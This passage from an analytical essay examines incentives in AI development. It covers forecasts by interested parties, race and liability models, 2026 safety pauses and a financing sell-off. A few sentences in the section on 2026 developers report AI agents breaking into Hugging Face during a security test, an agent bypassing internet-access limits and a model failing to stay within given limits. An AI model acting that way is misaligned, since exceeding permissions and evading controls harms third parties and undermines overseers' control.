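Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more willing to answer. Comparing industry with universities is also a crude way to measure financial stakes, because many industry researchers own no shares in a frontier developer and, as Thais notes, many leading academics receive substantial money from technology companies.

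### How earlier forecasts turned out

People with a stake in AI have sometimes been badly wrong. Thais quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who in 2015 called self-driving almost a solved problem. Two years later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for self-driving cars, said that "we can realize this vision right now". Fully driverless taxis took years longer to become an ordinary service, and only in some cities.

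The outsiders have also been wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced systems that had reached the gold-medal score. Both groups had been far too cautious, but the specialists, whose careers gave them more reason to be enthusiastic about AI, were closer.

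In the same tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The mathematics result gives some reason to trust the specialists more about the speed of progress, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about extinction, since a system can be good at mathematics and harmless.

Academic forecasts have moved towards the companies' optimism. Field cites an earlier survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2061 for AI to exceed human performance. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047. The researchers may still be wrong, but their revision shows that progress surprised them, mostly progress at companies they might have suspected of hype.

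Thais's own 2024 claim that the flaws of language models made them "perhaps of limited practical utility" has aged badly. Anthropic's customers alone have since paid it tens of billions of dollars, which would be surprising if she were right, though some may yet decide they overpaid.

Companies' forecasts of their own sales are a better test of whether insiders exaggerate, since outsiders can soon check them. Anthropic's most optimistic forecast for 2026 turned out to be much too low, while OpenAI's sales that autumn fell short of its target. These are only two companies in one year, but Anthropic's forecast is a counterexample to the idea that insiders always exaggerate.

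### What people give up

When people gain from being believed, their statements are weaker evidence of what they believe than actions that require them to give something up. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left the company and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, so strategic talk is a poor explanation for what he did. OpenAI later said that it wouldn't take back shares that former staff had already earned, but he didn't know that when he refused.

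When judging whether a resignation shows sincere concern about AI, how much the person gave up matters more than how dramatic the exit was. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75, so he gave up less of a career than a younger researcher would have. But leaving also removed a conflict of interest, which is a separate reason to take his later statements seriously.

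Signing a letter usually takes less sacrifice. Field cites the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Several heads of AI companies signed it, but it didn't commit them to anything, so their signatures are compatible with all four explanations. Signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 need the same scrutiny. A signature is stronger evidence of what someone believes if they owned shares that a slower pace would make less valuable, or risked losing a job, than if they already worked for a safety organisation.

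An employee who turns down a chance to sell shares, or an investor who puts most of their savings into AI, is probably sincere in their optimism. Executives who spend their shareholders' money on data centres provide much weaker evidence of their own beliefs. A sceptic who bets against AI shares also shows sincerity, but then stands to gain from bad news.

A sincere belief can still be wrong. Bénabou and Tirole describe self-signalling, in which people do something difficult partly to convince themselves. Like someone who has invested a fortune in a belief, someone who has given one up over it has a strong reason never to doubt it again. A resignation is therefore most useful as evidence of what the person believed just before resigning.

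### How much to discount a claim

A listener can evaluate a claim by asking how often this speaker would make it if it were true and how often if it were false, without deciding which of the four explanations is correct.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and then a developer's chief executive says that it will. The listener thinks an executive in that position would say so 90% of the time if it were true and, because of selection, hope or the need to raise money, 60% of the time if it were false. Out of 100 such situations, the executive would make the claim in 27 of the 30 where it is true and 42 of the 70 where it is false. The claim is therefore true in 27 of the 69 cases where the executive makes it, so hearing it raises the listener's estimate from 30% to 39%.

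If the speaker had less reason to exaggerate, and would make the claim only 15% of the time when it was false, the same claim would raise the listener's belief to 72%.

| Speaker | Makes the claim if it is true | Makes the claim if it is false | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would say it in any case | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Has a strong reason to say it | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Has little reason to say it | 90% | 15% | 72% |

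If a speaker would make a claim whether or not it was true, a listener who thought it 30% likely to be true before hearing it should still think so afterward. Critics who become more confident that a claim is false because the speaker has a financial stake in it are making a mistake, unless the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

Ten such executives making the same claim may provide little more evidence than one. If all ten entered the industry because they expected AGI, or are raising money from the same investors, most of them would make the claim whether or not it was true. A listener who treated the statements as independent evidence would raise their confidence in the claim from 30% to 96%.

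When a speaker has a stake in a claim, not making it can be more informative than making it. The executive in the second row would stay silent 10% of the time if AGI were close and 40% of the time if it weren't, so silence should lower a listener's belief that AGI is close from 30% to about 10%. By the same reasoning, listeners should pay particular attention when a chip maker predicts falling demand, a safety campaigner says a danger has receded, or a longtime sceptic admits that a system works.

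## Does the need for returns make developers more or less careful?

A developer whose managers believe that AI is dangerous may still release a risky model if caution would cost too much. Caution costs money because it means running tests, using chips for safety research and sometimes delaying a model that is ready to sell. Whether the need for returns encourages that spending depends mostly on who pays when something goes wrong.

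### Who pays for an accident

Companies pay for many of their own accidents. Customers can leave or sue, and an insurer can charge more for a riskier product. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of a $500 million claim, insuring against it costs at least $10 million a year, so halving that chance should save about $5 million a year.

The risk to a developer's reputation deters carelessness only if the carelessness is likely to be exposed. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers divide a market in proportion to their speed, and one that ignores safety precautions may be caught and earn nothing. Suppose ignoring them makes a developer twice as fast. Against a careful rival, it would win two-thirds of the market instead of half, so it can expect to earn more by being careless if the chance of exposure is below 25%, even before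 counting the money saved on precautions. If it becomes only 20% faster, the threshold is about 8%.

Limited liability weakens the incentive further, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1 billion and a company worth $1.5 trillion each run a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The small company can lose only $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. The large company could pay for all the damage, so its expected loss is $1 billion. Commercial success can therefore make a developer more careful by giving it more to lose.

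Courts usually act only after harm has occurred, and only if someone can prove who caused it. Some campaigners are trying to act sooner. The reporter Moran describes a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

### When companies bear the cost of their own mistakes

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates how much companies would spend on safety if accidents cost them money. The model has one AI provider and several competing firms that use the provider's AI in their products, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers, while the provider loses nothing directly.

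The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every firm.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

If *N* is the amount of useful safety data behind a firm's chatbot, each unit the firm produces costs it

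a + b / N^β

Here *a* is the accident cost that would remain with perfect training, *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β sets how quickly that cost falls. A firm buys data until the next piece would cost more than it saves. Suppose β is 1 and each piece of data costs $1. With *N* pieces, a firm's avoidable accidents cost $10,000 divided by *N*. The firm buys 100 pieces, because the next one would save only 99 cents.

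Competition between the firms encourages safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Because each firm ignores its rivals' losses, the firms spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. With ten firms, moderately similar products and β at 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for twice as much data as would be best for the industry. But adding rivals doesn't always increase safety, because each firm sells less and so gains less from reducing its accidents.

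The provider has a weaker incentive to spend on training, because bargaining gives it only part of the value that its training creates for the firms. For example, if it receives half of that value through flat subscription fees, and the value grows with the square root of the amount of data, it buys a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Firms that also train their own chatbots make up the difference, so the products are just as safe but cost more to make. If the firms rely entirely on the provider, its underspending can make the products less safe.

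Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, which the provider raises to cover it. A legal minimum for safety can raise spending on it, but a very strict one could make AI unprofitable. Competition from other providers affects the fees more than the spending on safety. Open-weight models can lower safety, because no provider has a reason to keep paying for training that benefits everyone who downloads the models.

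These results depend on Tsoy's assumptions that regulators enforce rules perfectly, that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and that AI doesn't help one firm drive the others out of the market. Accidents in Tsoy's economic model are small, frequent and expensive for the firm responsible. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes, so the model gives no reason to expect competition to prevent them.

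### The part of a catastrophe that a company never pays

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, counting staff options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times. If a company of that size could remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, doing so would be worth $1.5 billion to its shareholders, because they can lose no more than the whole company. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, the catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion, and removing the risk is worth $8 trillion, more than 5,000 times what it is worth to the shareholders.

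Valuing a life at $1 million is cautious by American standards. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses about $10 million for a 40-year-old American. But the comparison leaves out what outsiders gain from AI. Suppose the company could remove the risk only by delaying a model, losing $1 billion in profit each month. It would wait at most six weeks. If innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, each month of delay would cost society $50 billion, and society should still be willing to wait 160 months, or more than 13 years. Counting these benefits reduces the gap between private and social incentives from about 5,000-fold to about 100-fold.

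Managers would die in the catastrophe too, but this gives them little financial reason to be careful. To someone who values their own life at $10 million, a 0.1% chance of death is equivalent to losing $10,000. An executive with $100 million of shares would gain that much from a 0.01% rise in the share price. Most people also care about their families and strangers, so managers may be much more careful than this calculation implies, but because of their values rather than the company's need for returns.

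### How much risk could faster growth justify?

Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society that cares equally about everyone should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. At a 1% risk, the left side is 6%, which is less than the 10% growth, so society should continue. At a 2% risk, the left side is 12%, and society should stop immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

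As people get richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase. How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion, γ, or how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In the example with a 1% risk, society should stop when *v* reaches 10:

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
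| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, people still value extra consumption enough to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2 or more, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk. In a second version of the model, the extinction risk comes only once. If γ is 2 in this version, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth and only 7.1% for infinite consumption.

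Longer lives change the answer much more. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that extra years of life and the risk of extinction are measured in the same units, so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. He leaves out safety research during a delay, which could lower the risk and so give a reason to wait.

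A company that maximises its expected value behaves as though γ were zero, because it counts every dollar equally. It would accept any chance of ruin below 50% for a gamble that would otherwise double its value, far above what the society in Jones's model would accept for fast growth. Shareholders who own many companies may even prefer this, because they can survive the failure of one, though they can't diversify against extinction.

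### Why close rivals take more risks

Competition can make a developer less careful even when it would bear the consequences itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices gave them faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to their own risk. Risk preferences alone didn't explain the unsafe choices; fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early momentum all contributed. The stakes in a laboratory game are low, but indifference to harming outsiders can't explain the result, because the players' risk was their own.

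*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster the other 30%. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

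If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

safety = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins, and this is the point where the two effects balance. More teams reduce safety because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ at 2, so capability can count for up to twice as much as safety. It shows the probability of disaster.

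| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk of disaster in this model because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 has a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

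More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than safety. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Today's frontier developers publish test scores, and the leader is typically overtaken after about seven weeks, so their race resembles the model's case with good information and a narrow lead. But Armstrong and colleagues leave out customers, who might punish carelessness, and assume that one team wins permanently. Enmity may also be well below 1 in a commercial race, especially when companies such as Alphabet own shares in their rivals.

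In Gan's model of racing developers, the probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

In the same model, if one of the three developers slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the others slow only a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6%. The risk also stays high if developers spend more on safety without limiting speed. When each raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they all race faster, and the risk falls only to 54%.

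Openness has different effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes more dangerous when developers know how far their rivals have got. In Gan's model, publishing every discovery immediately slows developers down, because nobody can get ahead by racing. Real developers are nearer to the first situation, since they announce their results but keep most of their methods secret.

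### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Gan's result about lone restraint could be used to defend the change, since a pause by one company might not make the world much safer. Either way, competition weakened a safety promise, which is good evidence that rivalry affects how careful developers are.

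Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training meant to prepare the company's latest models for release, and a delay to its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

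The companies did give something up by pausing, but most pauses lasted weeks and followed embarrassing incidents. Reputation and liability should influence companies most in cases like the Hugging Face attack, which had an identifiable victim and culprit. The pauses are therefore evidence that companies respond to harm that could damage their reputation or make them liable. They are much weaker evidence that companies would stop because of a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

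OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release after internal tests found that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It was competing with Anthropic for customers at the time, but businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI may also have been protecting its sales. The delay was also short, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

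Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, Moran reports. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but it left the pace of development to agreement among companies. A developer would do the same if it wanted to slow down but feared losing to its rivals.

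When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Amodei went further, promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." If the February policy still applies, the two promises conflict whenever a rival is close behind. Keeping the new promise could be expensive, because recently released models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and a six-month pause in releases could drive away many customers.

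### What Anthropic's legal structure can prevent

Three parts of Anthropic's structure could help it keep such a promise. As a public benefit corporation, it has a duty to weigh the public interest as well as profit, so directors who delay a profitable model can defend the decision more easily if shareholders sue. The law doesn't require them to delay it, though, and gives them a lot of discretion in balancing the two. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. People harmed by its AI would have to rely on other laws.

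Because the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, other shareholders can't force a sale of the company or a change of strategy, even if a long pause makes the share price collapse. But the same votes would protect the founders if they broke their promise and put profit first.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to protect its public mission, limits the founders' power. The Tech Portal reports that the Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The board could block a release or replace the chief executive, but to do so in time it would need directors who understood the danger and were willing to act. The Trust's powers may not be permanent. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent.

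A board can have the legal right to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Anthropic's Trust could face the same threat, because Anthropic's employees also own shares that a long pause might make less valuable.

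None of these arrangements can stop customers from leaving, lenders from refusing new loans or rivals from releasing their own models. Anthropic has some protection for now because its cash easily covers the next year's purchase and lease payments, so it could pause for several months without asking investors for money. Its founders also have a personal reason to care about the share price, because they may have to wait up to a year before selling their shares.

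### Evidence that would count for each side

The best evidence that the need for returns makes developers more careful would be a developer delaying a valuable model for a long time, before any accident and with a rival close behind. Customers leaving a developer after a safety failure that hurt only outsiders, or insurers charging careful developers much less, would also support this view. Evidence that the need for returns makes developers less careful would be companies shortening their safety tests after a rival's release, weakening their promises whenever their lead shrinks, or lobbying for limits on their liability.

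Developers could make the question easier to answer by publishing the share of their computing power they use for safety research. If that share fell as competition intensified, rivalry would be the likely cause. If it rose with revenue, that would support the idea that successful companies become more careful because they have more to lose, although Gan's model suggests that they might use the extra safety to go faster.

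Anthropic's share price is another way to test whether investors reward caution. They do if it falls more after safety incidents than after model delays, and they punish caution more than carelessness if it falls after delays but barely reacts to incidents. But share prices reflect only what investors expect to gain or lose themselves, so even if the price fell after every accident, investors could still undervalue the prevention of a catastrophe by a factor of thousands.

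## What happens if the returns come late or not at all?

In autumn 2026 many investors began to doubt that AI would repay them on time. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. Two days later, Wheatley (2026) reported a sell-off in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. By the end of the month the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, had fallen about 10% from its peak, according to AI Central.

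November was worse. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4% after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite lost another 5.28%, wiping out its gains for the year (The Standard, *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*, 2026). At the low point on 25 November, the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its record, and an index of chip makers was more than 43% below its June peak. Anthropic's shares, less than a week after listing, traded 11% below their offer price (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026).

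Prices partly recovered until 4 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Nvidia fell nearly 8% and the Nasdaq Composite was down 2.4% that afternoon, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

Besides doubts about AI's returns, investors were reacting to rising inflation, proposed tariffs and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports an estimate by UBS analysts that pauses in construction put about 30% of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Such limits would mean fewer chip sales, but they could help companies whose data centres are already running by reducing competition.

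### Who has to borrow next

A fall in share prices hurts shareholders immediately, but it endangers a company only if the company needs to raise money. Most of the hyperscalers' 2025 bonds run for more than five years, so few of them are due soon. Meta's latest published cash flow figure, for the third quarter, is a small outflow, which the company could have avoided by cutting that quarter's capex by less than a tenth.

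CoreWeave has no such option. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on capital expenditure and generated $5.6 billion in cash from its operations. Its net interest cost in the third quarter was $846 million, four times its operating income, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026).

Lenders had been offering better terms until the summer. In June a builder of a CoreWeave data centre borrowed at 7%, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). That month CoreWeave issued its own bonds, without collateral, at a yield of just under 10%. The yield was about 15% by mid-October (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*) and almost 18% on 25 November. It fell to about 16% on 1 December (AktienCheck, *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*),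 then came close to 18% again on 4 December.

The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default gives a rough idea of the risk investors see. In early December, insuring $100 of its debt for five years cost about $11.67 a year. If lenders recovered 40% after a default, the insurer would pay $60, so the premium implies a yearly default risk of 11.67 / 60, or about 19%, and a 62% chance of default over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers charge extra for a risk that would hit them when their other AI investments were also losing money. Traders on Polymarket, a betting site, put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%.

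CoreWeave can still borrow cheaply against a strong customer. AktienCheck reports that in early December the company arranged a six-year loan of about $4.35 billion at about three percentage points above the benchmark rate, secured by chips that serve a contract with Meta. Its managers say they won't issue more unsecured bonds at current yields and will rely partly on customers' prepayments, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026). The loan and prepayments keep construction going, but each contract pledged to a new lender leaves less for the existing bondholders if CoreWeave fails.

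OpenAI's contracts, worth up to $22.4 billion, make up about a sixth of CoreWeave's order backlog, according to AktienCheck's *CoreWeave Aktie fällt 11 Prozent*. If investors refused OpenAI the new money it will probably need by 2028, OpenAI would buy less computing, CoreWeave would struggle to pay its lenders, and both would order fewer chips.

### When the collateral is a chip

Suppose a company borrows $80 against $100 of chips and repays $16 a year plus interest. The table shows how much the company still owes and what the chips would sell for if their resale price fell by 30% or 45% a year.

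| End of year | Loan outstanding | Chips, falling 30% a year | Chips, falling 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 | $70 | $55 |
| 2 | $48 | $49 | $30 |
| 3 | $32 | $34 | $17 |
| 4 | $16 | $24 | $9 |

If the borrower stops paying after two years, the lender loses nothing in the slower case and $18 of the remaining $48 in the faster one. Defaults could turn the slower case into the faster one, because lenders who repossess chips from several failed companies have to sell them at the same time. Those sales lower the price of other companies' collateral, so those companies can borrow less against it. Supplier guarantees like Broadcom's move some of the loss to the chip makers, most likely when their own sales are falling.

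The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes the evidence on how fast chips lose value as mixed, since the current shortage keeps older ones in demand. It adds that most AI debt so far has financed buildings, often over more than ten years, and that these could also become outdated if they can't support the latest chips. Chips will probably back more of the debt in future. JP Morgan estimates that companies may need more than $2 trillion over five years to buy them.

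### What officials said in 2026

In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund's chief economist thought an AI crash would not necessarily spread through the financial system, because companies were mostly paying for the boom with their own capital. A year later the fund was warning about debt. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe a review of 14 circular deals since 2023, in which investors supplied about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Even if the companies that received this money spent all of it on their commitments, they would need another $450 billion from customers or other funders.

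Investors have borrowed more as well. Hedge funds' share positions and loans for buying shares grew from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP between 2024 and 2026, according to Realtid's *IMF*. In July, losses on AI shares forced the hedge fund Situational Awareness to sell holdings to satisfy its lenders. Such forced sales push prices down further, whatever the sellers think of AI.

Bank of England staff modelled a crash in which American shares fall 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe bonds. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points, and higher borrowing costs account for more of that fall than lower share prices do. British banks could withstand a shock of this size, and staff thought a fall in shares alone was unlikely to threaten the financial system. But government bond markets keep working normally throughout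 the scenario, which makes the result less reassuring.

By November the Bank of England was calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank estimated the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion and expected the companies to issue over $305 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank for International Settlements had counted just over $100 billion for 2025.

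The autumn's fall in AI shares was a small test of these warnings. It did little harm to other markets, and major share indices were down only 4% to 6% over three months, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. One reason may be that most lenders still hold little AI debt. The five largest spenders accounted for only 3% of outstanding investment-grade dollar bonds at the end of 2025, but they issued more than 15% of new ones in early 2026. The same fall would therefore do more damage in 2028, after lenders had bought several more years of these bonds.

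### Railways, fibre and chips

Like Britain's railway mania, the telecoms boom of the late 1990s ended badly for investors but left a useful network behind.

| | British railways | American telecoms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment relative to GDP | Nearly 7% in 1847, the peak year | 0.8% a year on average, 1996–2003 | About 2.5% in 2026 |
| Fall in share prices | Railway shares lost about two-thirds, 1845–1850 | Nasdaq Composite lost 78%, 2000–2002 | Nasdaq-100 briefly down 20%, chip makers 43%, by 25 November 2026 |
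| What was left | About 6,000 miles of railway by 1850 | Fibre that mostly lay unused for years, then carried internet traffic | Buildings, power connections and ageing chips |

The Nasdaq's fall only roughly measures telecoms investors' losses, because the index covered many other companies. Some telecoms investors lost nearly everything. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea fibre, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

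Railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847 because investors had agreed to pay for their shares in instalments, and the companies demanded the money as they built. AI companies have also made long-term purchase commitments, so their capital spending could keep growing through 2027 even if investors have lost confidence. Continued spending would therefore be weak evidence that anyone still expected the investment to be profitable.

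AI equipment differs from track and fibre mainly in how quickly it wears out. Some lines from the 1840s still carry trains, and fibre can last 25 years or more. Suppose an investor needs a 10% annual return on $100 of equipment, and customers arrive three years late but then pay the yearly amount originally planned. If the equipment is fibre that lasts 25 years, the receipts are worth about $73 at the time of the investment, $27 less than the equipment cost. If it is chips that last five years, only two useful years remain, and the receipts are worth about $34, a shortfall of $66.

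A data centre's buildings and power supply last longer than its chips and would survive a delay better. They make up $300 billion of the $750 billion of capex in the earlier illustration, so a bust could leave behind sites and grid connections that later owners would use for new chips.

### What a bust would do to AI progress

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from using more computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, while algorithms became about three times as efficient. Using the midpoint of 4.5 for computing power, a new model is trained with the equivalent of 13.5 times as much computing power as one from the year before. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to split such a product, computing power supplies about 58% of the gain and algorithms 42%. This excludes improvements made after training,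 such as giving a model better tools.

If computing power stopped growing but algorithms kept improving as fast as before, progress would continue at about 42% of its current speed. That estimate is probably too high beyond the first year or two, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would gradually fade if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed, unless AI became much better at doing the research.

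Computing power could keep growing even in a bust, though. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five largest spenders had $620 billion of capital in 2022. If a quarter of their capital wears out each year, their spending would bring the total to about $1.4 trillion by the end of 2026. Replacing a quarter of that would cost about $360 billion a year, slightly less than they spent in 2025. Their capex could therefore fall by half without shrinking the stock, and the replacement chips would be faster than the old ones. These figures are approximate because some of the capital is warehouses and ordinary servers.

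Developers could also shift existing chips from experiments to final training runs. If those runs still use only about a tenth of research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a developer could make one run nearly ten times larger without buying more chips. That equals about 18 months of scaling at recent growth rates, but the developer could do it only once and would have to give up most of its experiments.

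Existing models would probably stay on sale. Anthropic's customers pay far more than it costs to run Claude for them, so even if a developer went bankrupt, its new owners would probably have reason to keep selling access. Anyone could keep using open-weight models.

Buyers of bankrupt companies' equipment could charge less for computing. Suppose a data centre cost $100 and must earn about $26 a year for five years to repay its owner, plus $26 a year for running costs. Someone who buys it for $30 needs to earn only about $8 a year above running costs, so they can cut the price by about a third. Start-ups and universities would benefit, but owners of similar data centres would have to match the price or lose customers. Anthropic would benefit less than rivals with flexible contracts, because it must pay for most of its computing at prices already agreed.

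The obvious buyers are companies with large older businesses, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, although they might be short of cash too. CNA reports that Elon Musk has predicted failures among companies like CoreWeave but called the idea of SpaceX buying one "pointless". If few others wanted to buy, a handful of large companies could control more of the world's computing power and, through it, the pace of AI research.

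### Large losses in a transformed economy

Investors could lose most of their money even if AI transformed the economy. Customers might arrive only after the first generation of chips had worn out, leaving the returns to later owners. Competition might also pass nearly all the gains to the businesses that use AI. Roughly this happened with Britain's railways and the fibre network, though neither changed the economy as much as some AI companies predict AI will.

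Whether a bust would be evidence against transformative AI depends on its cause. If interest rates rose or voters blocked data centres, investors would learn almost nothing about the technology. If customers cancelled because AI wasn't saving them money, that would be good evidence against a transformation in the next few years, though not against a later one. If models stopped improving while developers were still adding computing power, that would be much stronger evidence against current methods. But a bust could also cut off the computing power needed to test whether those methods still improve models.

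OpenAI's stalled revenue is weak evidence on this question, because customers who disliked its latest model could buy another company's. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, shares in the Chinese developer MiniMax rose almost 50% at one point in the same week, after it released a model to strong reviews.
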